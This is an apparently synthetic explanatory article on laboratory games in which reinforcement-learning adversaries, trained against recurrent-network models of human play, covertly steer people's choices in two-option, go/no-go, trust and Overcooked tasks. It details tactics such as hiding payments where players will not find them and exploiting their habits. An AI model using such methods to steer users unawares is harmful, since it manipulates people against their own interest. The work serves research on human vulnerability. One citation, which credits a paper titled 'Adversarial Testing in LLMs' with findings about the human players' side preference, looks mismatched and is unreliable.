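# Experimental games that test whether machines can influence human behaviour

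## How a game can test whether a machine influences people

Psychologists and computer scientists use laboratory games to test whether an automated agent can change what people choose. The agent controls part of the game, such as which choices earn money, and the researchers give it a goal. If players behave differently than they would have without the agent's choices, the agent has influenced them. Researchers keep the games simple so that there are few other explanations for a change in behaviour.

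*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes one of the simplest of these games. A player chooses between two options, say left and right, 100 times. Before each choice, a hidden program assigns a payment to left, right, both or neither. The player then learns only whether the chosen option paid. Over the 100 trials, the program must assign a payment to each option exactly 25 times. The program is designed to get the player to choose left as often as possible.

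Suppose the program writes its list of payments in advance. A player who always picked left would earn 25 payments, as would one who always picked right, and one who tossed a coin each time would earn 25 on average. Neither side pays more, so if players as a group still pick left far more than half the time, the likely cause is how the program placed the payments.

### The parts of an influence experiment

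This small game has the basic parts of such an experiment. A player acts and gets feedback. A machine works towards an objective by controlling one channel through which the game reaches the player (here the payments), and a budget limits what it may do with that channel. For comparison, the researchers also need a record, or at least a good estimate, of how people play when nothing is steering them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built three experiments on this plan in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

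| | Two-option choice | Go/no-go task | Multi-round trust task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's action | Pick the left or right square | Press the space bar or hold back | Invest part of a sum of money |
| What the player sees | A smiling or sad face after each pick | A shape that calls for pressing or for holding back | The partner's repayment |
| What the machine controls | Which picks would pay | The order of the shapes | The size of each repayment |
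| Objective | More picks of one chosen side | More errors | High earnings for the machine, or equal earnings |
| Limit on the machine | 25 payments per side | A fixed number of each shape | It can repay only out of what it has received |
| Comparison | An even split of picks | The same shapes in random order | Repayments chosen at random |

Dezfouli and colleagues call the machine an adversary, although its objective need not be harmful. One version, for example, aims for equal earnings. In the two-option game, the target action is the option the adversary promotes. The bias is the percentage of trials on which players choose that option, so 50% means no preference. A closed-loop adversary reacts to the player's past actions, while an open-loop adversary acts without seeing them.

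The comparison is weakest in the two-option game, where the even split is assumed rather than measured. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, warn that some participants in behavioural experiments just press buttons at random, perhaps favouring one of them. If the target were left for every player, a shared preference for left would look like influence. Varying the target side between players cancels out this preference on average.

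### Why the machine needs a budget

The two-option game needs a budget. Without one, the program could reward every left pick and no right pick, players would soon settle on left, and the experiment would only confirm what psychologists have known for over a century. Thorndike (1911) named this the law of effect in *Animal Intelligence*. An animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation when satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely when discomfort does. Timing matters too. Thorndike reckoned that a cat would quickly learn to turn a button that opened its box after one second, but would almost certainly never learn if the door took 500 seconds to open.

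Dezfouli and colleagues impose their budgets "to avoid triviality". Once each side must have 25 payments, the designer can no longer work out what to do from the law of effect, since it doesn't quantify the value of a payment early in the session relative to one near the end. Dan and Loewenstein compare the problem to running a weekly seminar with guest lecturers. The organiser knows which few lecturers are interesting and has to spread them over the year so that students keep coming.

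If each of two sides has 25 payments spread over 100 trials, there are about 6 × 10^46 possible lists of payments (the square of "100 choose 25"). Researchers call such a list a reward schedule. A static schedule is fixed before the session begins, while a dynamic one depends on what the player has done so far.

The adversary has a good deal of freedom because the quota counts every payment the program assigns, whether or not the player collects it. If the program assigns a payment to the right-hand option on a trial where the player picks left, it uses up one of its 25 right-hand payments and the player never finds out.

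### Influence, prediction and persuasion

A program can beat people at a game without influencing them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 52 students each play 300 rounds for money against a computer. The program kept several models of each player, each a table of which move tended to follow the last one, two, three or more moves. In every round it used the model that had scored best over the last five or ten rounds. It beat more than 95% of the students, and against one of them it won 198 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47. It won by finding habits in the students' play. Some students may have changed their habits as they lost, but the program did not need them to, and the score does not measure whether they did.

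The sure protection against this sort of opponent is to play each move at random with equal probability, but *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes that people do this badly. In *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020) trained networks on records from earlier studies, including 168,386 decisions in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. This is an even purer case of prediction, because the players had made those decisions long before and the networks could not affect them.

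A program can also change how people play without being given a result to bring about. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022), 40 people played rock-paper-scissors against one computer opponent that followed a simple rule on 70% of rounds and another that played randomly. Against the random opponent, people won about a third of rounds and showed no particular pattern as a group. Against the rule-follower, they learned to exploit the rule, winning 49% of rounds and losing 24%. The computer's moves altered the players' behaviour, but the program had no target behaviour to produce, so the experiment could not show whether a machine can steer people toward a chosen one.

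Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, put the difference between predicting and steering into a formula. They consider a predictive model that, once in use, may change the very behaviour it predicts. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a certain video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor likelier to watch it. Call the model now in use φ and a proposed replacement θ. Write D(φ) for how people behave while φ is in use, and Risk(θ, D) for the average error of θ on behaviour D. The error that θ will have after its release is then

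Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the bracket is the new model's error on people as they now are. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing it learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by people behaving differently once the new model is in place, and reducing that change is steering. The equation is true by simple arithmetic, but it shows that a low error after release can come from either source. A rock-paper-scissors program can win by learning alone. An influence experiment tries to isolate something like the bracket, so a player who would have picked left anyway is not evidence that the machine has influence. An adversary still needs to predict fairly well how a player will respond to each thing it might do.

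The adversaries in the table above influence players by changing what happens to them, whereas persuasion works through advice. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* describes a game in which a player sees a pie chart of the true odds before betting on blue or green. A human adviser, whose private information is right 80% of the time, then recommends a colour by holding up a card. The card may sway the player, who can still weigh the advice or ignore it. But a player who does not know that a program is placing the payments has no adviser to distrust.

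### Learning rules as formulas

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, living or artificial, can use rewards to improve its choices without being shown the right answers. Researchers use it in these experiments both to model the human player and to train the adversary.

The model of the player that turns up most often is Q-learning. It gives each option a number, Q, for the reward that the player expects from it. After each pick the player receives a reward r, here 1 for a payment and 0 for none, and updates the number for the option picked:

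Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The prediction error, r − Q, is the difference between what the player got and what the player expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference goes into the new estimate. Wilson and Collins call the formula the Rescorla-Wagner rule, while *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* uses it under the name Q-learning. Full Q-learning has another term for what a choice makes possible later, which modellers drop when choices have no later consequences. On a dynamic schedule, choices do have later consequences, and a player who learns by the short formula will overlook them.

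The player also needs a way of turning the two numbers into a pick. The softmax rule gives the better option the higher probability without making it certain:

P(left) = exp(β·Q_left) / [exp(β·Q_left) + exp(β·Q_right)]

At β = 0 the player picks at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably the player takes the option with the higher Q. Take a player with α = 0.3 and β = 3 who starts with both values at zero and happens to pick left three times running:

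| Trial | Reward | Update of Q_left | Chance of picking left next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30 | 71% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.30) = 0.21 | 65% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.21 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.21) = 0.447 | 79% |

Q_right is still zero at the end because the player has not tried right. It would be zero even if the program had attached a payment to right on all three trials, since the player would not have seen those payments. The two payments on the left have raised the player's chance of picking left from one half to almost four in five.

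People may not learn this way. Wilson and Collins compare Q-learning with other rules, including one that repeats a rewarded action and drops an unrewarded one, and another that repeats recent actions whether or not they were rewarded. Q-learning also doesn't model an opponent. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* contrasts it with "fictitious play", in which the player tracks how often the opponent takes each action and responds to that. An adversary tuned to the wrong rule may intervene at the wrong points in the game.

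A recurrent neural network lets researchers avoid settling on a rule in advance. The network carries a list of numbers, its internal state x, from one trial to the next. On each trial it computes a new state from the old one, the player's last action a, the last reward r and whatever is now on the screen, o:

x_t = f(x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t)

A softmax step then turns the state into a probability for each possible action. Q-learning has the same form, with the two Q values as the state and the update formula as f. In the network, however, f contains many adjustable weights, which researchers fit to records of real play. For each choice a person made, the fitting procedure adds a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that choice. A choice rated at 80% adds 0.22 and one rated at 10% adds 2.3, so lowering the total penalty brings the network closer to what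 people did. Dezfouli and colleagues used networks with only three to ten units in the recurrent layer. They call the fitted network the learner model, and it stands in for people while the adversary trains.

### Nudges and adversarial examples

The idea of influencing people's choices without changing the objective values of their options comes from behavioural economics. Dan and Loewenstein credit the economist Richard Thaler with the term "choice architecture", which means using psychological insights to "nudge" people in this way. In the standard example, making "donate" the default raises the share of people willing to donate their organs. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) cites increases of 16% to 57% from that change.

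Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also report that the wider evidence for nudging has held up badly. A meta-analysis that corrected for journals' tendency to print positive results put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. The researchers argue for measuring nudges in well-controlled settings rather than concluding that nudging is hopeless. The two-option game is one such setting, because its quota keeps the two sides equal by construction. Dan and Loewenstein also asked whether numerical models of learning could do better than a choice architect's rules of thumb. They call the use of such models choice engineering.

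The word "adversary" comes to these experiments through research on image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They made a well-known network label every picture in a set of examples "ostrich", using changes that the eye can hardly detect. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while much smaller calculated changes reduced accuracy to zero.

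In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained how tiny changes to a picture can greatly increase a neural network's error. They limited the change in each pixel to a tiny amount, ε, and moved every pixel by that amount in whichever direction increased the error. Each change has little effect alone, but a picture has many pixels and the effects add up. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports that most convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, share this weakness. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that such changes also affect how people classify pictures, though far less than they affect machines.

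Dezfouli and colleagues applied the idea to human choice. A sequence of rewards or stimuli replaces the picture, the target action replaces the wrong label, and the budget replaces the limit on pixels. The analogy is inexact, partly because a quota of 25 payments per side does not by itself hide the change the way a limit on pixels does. A researcher can also calculate exactly how a network's error responds to each pixel but cannot do the same for a person, so the learner model is necessary.

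### What each game isolates

The two-option game isolates action selection, the process by which people come to prefer one action over another based on the rewards. The game requires no skill and has no visible partner, and players have only the payments to guide their choices.

In the go/no-go task, the player knows the correct response to every shape. The player should press the space bar in 90% of the 350 trials, so pressing becomes a habit. The rare shapes test whether the player can hold back from pressing, which psychologists call response inhibition. The adversary can only reorder the shapes, so any extra errors must come from when the rare ones appear.

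The multi-round trust task involves decisions that depend on how another party behaves. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much or as little as it chooses. Researchers have used computer trustees in such games before. *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning* describes one that returned between 100% and 200% of what the player had invested, and another that returned between 50% and 100%. Those trustees varied their repayments within a set range to show how trust forms, whereas the trustee of Dezfouli and colleagues chooses its repayments to bring about a result.

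The trust task is the hardest of the three to interpret. An investor who sends more after a generous repayment may have come to trust the trustee, or may just be repeating what paid last time, as a player does in the two-option game.

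## Training a machine to steer players

Dezfouli and colleagues built the adversaries for all three games in the same way. They recorded people playing without an adversary and fitted a learner model to the records. They then trained the adversary against that model in simulation before it played against new people.

### Step 1: a model of ordinary play

The records for the two-option game came from 484 people whose choices Dan and Loewenstein had already published. For the go/no-go task, 770 people responded to shapes in random order, and for the trust task, 232 people invested with a trustee that repaid at random. The researchers kept only go/no-go participants who made fewer than 32 errors, and applied the same cut-off when they later tested the adversary.

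The learner model is a recurrent network built from gated recurrent units. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, recomputed on every trial, that sets how much of the old internal state the network keeps and how much it overwrites. This allows a payment from many trials ago to go on affecting the network's predictions. The loss that the researchers trained the network to reduce is the penalty of −log p from the previous section, summed over all people and trials:

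L(Θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

Θ stands for all the weights in the network, and πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ) is the probability the network assigned to the action person n took on trial t. Over a 100-trial game, a network that assigned a probability of 50% to each action a person took would add 69.3 to the loss for that person, while one that assigned 70% would add 35.7.

A network can also lower its loss by memorising chance patterns in the data, which makes it worse at predicting new players. To guard against this, the researchers used tenfold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine and measured the loss on the tenth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. They used the results to decide when to stop training and whether to use 3, 5, 8 or 10 units. They chose 10 units for the two-option game, 8 for the go/no-go task and 3 for the trust task, then trained a network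 of the chosen size on all the data for each game.

In the trust task, the model's only record of an investor is three numbers. It uses the same weights for all players, so it represents two people identically if they have made the same choices and received the same payments.

### Step 2: an adversary trained in simulation

The researchers next froze the learner model, so its weights no longer changed. The simulated player still learns during a game, because its internal state changes after every trial, but the rule by which it learns stays the same, so the adversary has a fixed problem to solve. *Deep mechanism design* explains that when a machine and its players adapt to each other at similar speeds, the machine's policy fits how the players used to behave, and training can become unstable.

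In each simulated trial of the two-option game, the adversary receives the learner model's state and assigns a payment to left, right, both or neither. The program draws a pick from the learner model's probabilities and delivers the payment if that option has one. The adversary earns a reward if the pick was the target action. The learner model then updates its state before the next trial.

A payment now can change picks many trials later, so the adversary needs a method that takes delayed effects into account. The short learning formula in the previous section left out the term for later consequences. The full version of Q-learning includes it:

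Q(s, c) ← Q(s, c) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, c′) − Q(s, c)]

Here s is the situation, c is the adversary's choice in it, and r is the adversary's own reward. The maximum is over the choices c′ available in the next situation, s′, and γ sets how much future reward counts. Suppose the target is left and the simulated player is almost certain to pick left. Assigning a payment to the right then gains the adversary nothing on this trial. Its value comes from the second term, because the adversary has one fewer right-hand payment to place later, when the player might find it. There are far too many situations to list in a table, so deep Q-learning uses a neural network to estimate the values.

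| | Two-option choice | Go/no-go task | Multi-round trust task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary receives | The learner model's state and choice probabilities, the trial number, the payments assigned to each side so far | The trial number and how many of each shape have appeared | The learner model's state and choice probabilities, the latest investment, the round number |
| What it puts out | A value for each of four ways to assign payments | The probability that the next shape calls for pressing | A value for each of five repayments, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 |
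| What earns it reward | Each pick of the target action | Errors | For high earnings, the money it keeps each round; for equal earnings, a penalty after round ten equal to the gap |
| Training method | Deep Q-learning | Advantage actor-critic | Deep Q-learning |

The program that runs the game enforces the budget, overriding the adversary where necessary. Once the adversary has assigned 25 payments to one side, that side gets no more. If the number of trials left equals the number of payments a side still needs to reach 25, that side pays on every remaining trial. For example, if the adversary had assigned only 15 payments to the right by trial 90, the right would pay on all of the last ten. The adversary can plan around these rules because its inputs include the running counts. The go/no-go program likewise ensures that players must hold back on exactly 35 of the 350 shapes.

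Dezfouli and colleagues say they used a different training method, actor-critic, for the go/no-go task because of the task's length. One network, the actor, outputs probabilities for the next action, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. When a choice turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. The researchers also gave the actor a small reward for varying its choices, so that it would not settle on one pattern too early. The go/no-go adversary knows only the trial number and the counts, so if it did not choose by probability, every player would see the same order of shapes.

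Dezfouli and colleagues decided against training the adversary by having it play against people, because people respond slowly and the training needs a very large number of trials. To find good settings for the two-option game, they tried 18 combinations, checked each at nine points during training, and ran 2,000 simulated games per check, or 324,000 games in total. Participants received a basic payment of $0.40, so playing those games with people would have cost about $130,000, not counting the training itself. A learner model can also be fitted to existing data, as in the two-option game, and reused. Both trust-task adversaries used a model fitted to data from the same 232 investors.

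Learning directly from people may be practical when a game is very small and feedback is continuous. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) tested a learning algorithm with people recruited online, who tried to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's size depended on both the person's action and the machine's, and each action was only one or two numbers.

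Before turning to people, Dezfouli and colleagues checked the method on players whose learning rule they knew. They generated records from 1,000 simulated Q-learners, fitted a learner model to them and trained an adversary against it. The adversary reached a bias of 73.8% against the learner model and 73.4% against the real Q-learning program, so the model was a good enough copy of the program. Adversaries did not transfer well between kinds of player, so the quality of the human model matters a great deal. The adversary trained on the human model reached only 55.2% against the model of Q-learners, and the one trained on the model of Q-learners reached 58.1% against the human model.

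### Step 3: play against people

When a person plays the two-option game, the learner model tracks the person's picks instead of making its own. After each trial, it receives the pick and the payment that followed, and updates its state as if it had made the pick itself. The adversary uses this state to assign the next payments, forming a closed loop in which the person's picks affect later payments.

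A closed-loop adversary therefore trains against the learner model and then relies on it for all its information about the player. If the model's estimate of what a player has learned so far is wrong, the adversary receives a misleading state and may place its payments badly.

The open-loop adversary of the go/no-go task doesn't need the learner model once training is over. Its training rewards depended on simulated errors, but it receives no responses during the experiment. It can exploit tendencies that players share, such as making more errors late in the session, but it cannot adjust to one person's lapse of attention. It is also simpler to run. The researchers ran it inside the player's browser because the go/no-go shapes follow each other too quickly for the browser to exchange messages with a server on every trial, as it did in the other two games.

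Each of the three kinds of adversary moved people towards its objective, though the two-option adversary was less effective against people (a bias of 70%) than against the learner model (76.4%). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those in the training data. The learner model may also have mispredicted how people respond to an adversary, which is a more general problem for the method.

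### When the learner model is wrong

The learner model is fitted only to ordinary play, but the adversary searches for the sequence of events that best produces the target behaviour, and such sequences may be rare in ordinary play. This is covariate shift, a difference between the situations in which a model is fitted and those in which it is used, and it can make the model's predictions poor. If the random trustee in the trust task picked each repayment with equal probability from the five levels, only about 2 of the 232 investors would have received a full repayment in each of the first three rounds. An adversary that repaid everything in those rounds would be relying on predictions based on almost no data.

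Training the adversary makes errors in the learner model matter more. If the model wrongly predicts that an odd sequence of payments has a powerful effect, training will lead the adversary to that sequence because it works in simulation. The adversary may then be exploiting a fault in the network that people don't share.

Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small because a network with few units has less room for elaborate responses to situations missing from its training data, though it can still be wrong about them. They also describe a second remedy that they did not try, which is to test the adversary on people, add the new records to the data, refit the learner model, train a new adversary and repeat. The new records come from the situations for which the old model lacked data. They conjecture that this procedure will often converge.

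In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this with a helpful aim. In their game, a program distributes money from a common pool to four players, who each decide how much to return. Returned money grows by 40%. The researchers trained recurrent networks to imitate human players, then trained the program to distribute the money so that the imitation players took home as much as possible. They then tested the program on people and used all the data collected so far to train a new version.

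They also made covariate shift less likely from the start. The people whose play they imitated had played under many distribution rules, chosen at random from the range between equal shares and shares proportional to what each player had returned. When the trained program later played with new people, the outcomes closely matched those of the simulated games, even though its policy was not one of these rules. This is good evidence that training on varied data can help a model work somewhat beyond the situations it was fitted to. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* used the same sequence of imitation, training and human testing in an investment game, and likewise notes that the new human data could be used for another round.

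An experimenter can also choose the data that will expose a model's faults. Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, had 1,400 people each make 50 guesses about whether the next item in a sequence would be 0 or 1. There were 14 versions of the task, with 100 people in each. The researchers fitted a seven-unit network to one version and then searched for the version with the largest value of

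regret = accuracy of an ideal learner − accuracy of the fitted network.

The researchers collected human play on that version, refitted the network to all the data and searched again. The first version was like a biased coin, so the network had only learned how often people follow the more common outcome. The search then picked a sequence that alternated almost perfectly, which defeats that strategy. People did better on every version chosen this way than the network had predicted, an effect of covariate shift. By the sixth version, refitting hardly changed the network's accuracy.

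The resulting networks had a smaller worst-case error than networks fitted to randomly chosen versions. They also followed human guesses more closely on two new sequences, despite having a third less data than the comparison network. This supports the conjecture that refitting converges, but only for a family of tasks fully described by four numbers. The possible histories of a 100-trial reward game are much more varied.

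### Learning from recorded play alone

Another approach trains the machine directly on records of human play, without a simulated player. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning, or batch reinforcement learning in older work. Dezfouli and colleagues considered this approach but preferred their own, partly because it let them study the adversary's policy by watching how the learner model responded.

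*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) applies the offline approach to a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. The machine controls one cook and a person controls the other. The machine influences the person through its cook's actions, such as leaving a plate within reach or standing in the way.

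The records contained no examples of the influence that Hong and colleagues wanted, but they expected the machine to assemble it from pieces of different games. In one game, a player changes plans and drops a plate on the counter. In another, a player notices a plate nearby and picks it up. A method that estimates the value of each situation can join the two, because putting a plate near the partner leads to a situation from which partners often serve the soup.

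Covariate shift is a problem for offline learning too, because the machine may overestimate the value of actions that nobody in the records took. Hong and colleagues used a method called conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the usual training error:

penalty = α × [average of log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, recorded action)]

The first average rises when any action has a high estimated value, while the second rises only when the recorded actions do. Reducing the penalty therefore lowers the estimated values of actions that the records don't support. Here α sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the learning rate.

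For their first experiment, Hong and colleagues collected 20 games, each 1,200 time steps long, between pairs of people playing under the normal rules. In five more games, one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients to the counters without the other player knowing about the reward. The researchers then changed the scoring. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. They recalculated the rewards in the recorded games to fit the new scoring and trained the machine on the result.

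Ten people played with the offline learner and with the alternatives, for 30 games of 400 steps per method in each kitchen. The offline learner scored higher than a program that imitated the recorded players, one that imitated only the ten best games, and one trained in simulation with a population of artificial partners. In one game, the offline learner put a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion to serve the soup. The researchers checked that this manoeuvre did not occur in the recorded games.

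The second experiment aimed to change a partner's strategy for the rest of the game. The researchers added a network that compressed the last four situations into eight numbers, and trained it so that the partner's next action could be predicted from those numbers. The machine used this small model of the partner only to estimate the partner's strategy, never to simulate games. The training data were 20 games per kitchen in which one player knew that tomato soups counted double and the other knew only that some information was missing. The machine learned to block the way to the onions until the partner headed for the tomatoes. It scored higher than a version that received the same history without the added network, and both did much better than versions that received only the current situation.

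A higher score could mean only that the machine cooks better. To test this, Hong and colleagues paired each version with a scripted partner that always fetched onions whatever the machine did. All the versions then scored about the same, so the advantage with human partners must have come from how the people reacted. This control is the study's best evidence of influence. They also report that the score was far higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because the kitchen starts empty and nobody can deliver a soup until one has cooked. Scores measure influence only indirectly, whereas counting how often partners fetched tomatoes with and without the blocking would have measured it directly. The study also had only ten participants.

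The offline approach needs little data; the first experiment used 30,000 recorded time steps in all. But it provides no simulated player to test methods on, so Hong and colleagues had to try each method on people to learn how well it worked. Dezfouli and colleagues used simulated players to compare 162 versions of an adversary before anyone played against it.

### Newer models of human choice

Since 2020, psychologists have built models that predict human choices better than Q-learning does, and an adversary could be trained against some of them.

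Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted small networks, some with only one to four units, to the choices of individual animals and people. In the animal tasks, these networks outperformed more than 30 classical models at predicting choices. For people, 5 to 20 units worked best, close to the range Dezfouli and colleagues had used. Networks this small are also easier to interpret, because a researcher can plot how each reward changes the player's preference.

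Training a separate network for each person would let an adversary tell apart two players with the same history, but it would take a lot of data. Ji-An and colleagues needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before their networks outperformed the classical models. They reduced this number by training one large network on all subjects, then training a small network for each subject to match the large one's probabilities. For one mouse, this cut the trials needed from 3,000 to 350. The two-option game lasts only 100 trials, and an adversary would need the personal model before it started steering.

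In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues looked for what the classical models leave out. They recorded 862 people making 617,871 choices among four options whose payments drifted over time. The best classical model predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, and a recurrent network predicted 68.3%. The researchers then built a hybrid that kept the structure of the classical model but replaced its formulas with flexible networks, and it predicted only 60.8%. The classical model's weakness is therefore that it reduces the past to one running value per option plus the last action, while people draw on a richer record of events. An adversary trained against Q-learning would miss any opportunity that depends on that richer record.

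Centaur is a much larger model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, against 0.56 for models designed for the particular experiments. This means it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also predicted choices in some kinds of experiment that were not in its training data, so an adversary's designer might not need new recordings for each game.

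A simulated player used for training must predict a person's next choice, but it must also play whole games, with each choice following from its own earlier ones. A model that usually repeats the last choice predicts real people quite well, since they often repeat themselves. When it plays a whole game on its own, however, it may stay with one option long after that option has stopped producing rewards.

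Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a weakness of this sort in Centaur. In one test, an option paid 80% of the time for 50 trials and then only 20%, and some of the players Centaur simulated never switched away from it. That test compared Centaur with a simple learning program rather than with people, but Centaur also departed from human behaviour in two other tasks. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played one of these, a game about when to explore, much as people do. They had measured earnings and how strongly players sought information, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often players picked the better option as the game went on. An adversary works by changing players' choices over time, so the second measure is closer to what the model it trains against has to reproduce.

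Centaur is also slow. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), it simulated 25 participants for each of fifty experiments, with about 96 choices per participant, to help researchers develop theories. The run took roughly 24 hours on one high-end processor. At that rate, the 324,000 games that Dezfouli and colleagues used to choose their two-option adversary would take about nine months.

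A smaller general model may suit the purpose better. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) describes CORE, a model built from established ideas about memory and learning and fitted to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. CORE has far fewer parameters than Centaur and predicted choices better in 47 of 62 studies. When it played the experiments by itself, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original studies. It did best on exploration (11 of 11) and reinforcement learning (10 of 11), and worst on language and social judgement (7 of 12). These results suggest that CORE is more promising as a partner for the two-option game than for the trust task, although none of the tests involved an opponent trying to steer it.

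As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained an adversary against a tiny recurrent network or Centaur and then tested it on people. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, is the closest work, but it uses four-unit networks fitted to behaviour in the two-option and go/no-go tasks to analyse how adversarial steering works and how to detect it.

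## Action selection: choosing between two equally rewarded options

In the two-option game, a player chooses between two squares 100 times and sees only whether the chosen square gave a reward. The adversary must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. Dezfouli and colleagues showed each reward as a smiling face and paid participants $0.01 for each one they earned, on top of their basic payment.

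A player can learn about a square only by picking it, and each pick is a missed chance to learn about the other square. The game measures both how people learn an option's value from experience and how much they explore, which means trying an option that currently looks worse to find out more about it. Someone who learned perfectly from every face they saw but seldom explored could still badly underrate the square they neglected.

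People also bring habits to the game that have little to do with value. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019, *Models that learn how humans learn*) recorded 101 people pressing one of two buttons to earn snacks. Two thirds of them were patients with depression or bipolar disorder. People tended to repeat their last press, but healthy participants became more likely to switch the longer they had stayed with one button. Some participants alternated between the buttons in runs of equal length. Runs of a single press made up about 45% of all runs among the patients with bipolar disorder and 17% among the healthy participants.

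Pattern seeking is another such habit. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that people value regularity for its own sake, and will stay with an option whose payments follow a pattern they can track even if doing so earns nothing extra. An adversary can exploit any of these habits, so a high bias is evidence that where the payments were placed changed people's choices, but it doesn't identify the habit responsible.

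### Results with simulated players and with people

The adversary's bias of 73.4% against Q-learning programs was close to the 70% that Dan and Loewenstein had reached in a similar simulation. Their network was trained directly against a Q-learner, whereas the newer adversary had only a record of the Q-learners' choices to learn from. Reacting to the player seems to have helped in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, since their best list of payments fixed in advance produced a bias of 64%. The obvious plan of putting all the target payments first and all the others last produced only 55%.

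For the human experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues recruited 157 new players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The players picked the target on 70% of trials on average, and a difference this large from an even split would be very unlikely to arise by chance (P < 0.001).

The even split is an assumed baseline, but the records of the 484 people used to build the learner model give some idea of how a group without an adversary would have played. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* that those players had no significant preference for the target and leaned slightly towards the other option. A natural preference for one side is therefore unlikely to explain the 70%.

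The learner model had predicted 76.4%, a shift of 26.4 points from an even split. People shifted 20 points, about three quarters as far. The gap more likely has to do with how well the network represented the people who played than with the training method, because there was almost no such gap with Q-learners.

The two groups of people may have differed, and the old players had also played under somewhat different conditions. According to *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*, a description of the data that Dan and Loewenstein released, 400 people played with 25 payments on each side and another 100 with 33 on one side and 17 on the other. The 484 therefore probably include some people for whom one side was better.

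A bigger difference is that the schedules in those records did not react to the player. If 25 payments are spread at random over 100 trials, someone who tries a side ten times has about a 1 in 20 chance of finding no payment. An adversary that hides payments on that side could make such runs common. This is probably a case of covariate shift, because the learner model had few examples of whether people become curious, suspicious or bored after a run like this.

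Inattentive players could also account for some of the gap, since the researchers kept all 157 players in the analysis. If a quarter of them had chosen at random and the rest had behaved as the model predicted, the average would have been 69.8%. But the 484 players whose data trained the learner model presumably included some inattentive ones too, so inattention would help explain the gap only if the new group had a larger share of such players. Checking the model's predictions against each choice in the new games would help to separate these explanations, but Dezfouli and colleagues report only the average bias.

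### The adversary's tactics

To see how the adversary biased choices, Dezfouli and colleagues looked at individual games between it and the learner model, which was trained on human data. The tactics below therefore worked on a simulated person.

They all serve one aim, which is to have the player find the target payments and miss the others. Write pₜ for the probability that the player picks the non-target side on trial t. The average number of non-target payments the player will find is

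expected number found = Σ pₜ, summed over the 25 trials on which the non-target side pays.

If the adversary placed these payments without regard to the player, and the player picked the non-target side 30% of the time, the player would find 7.5 of them on average. If it placed them only on trials where the player had a 10% chance of picking that side, the player would find 2.5. By contrast, the adversary tries to place target payments on trials where the player is likely to pick the target.

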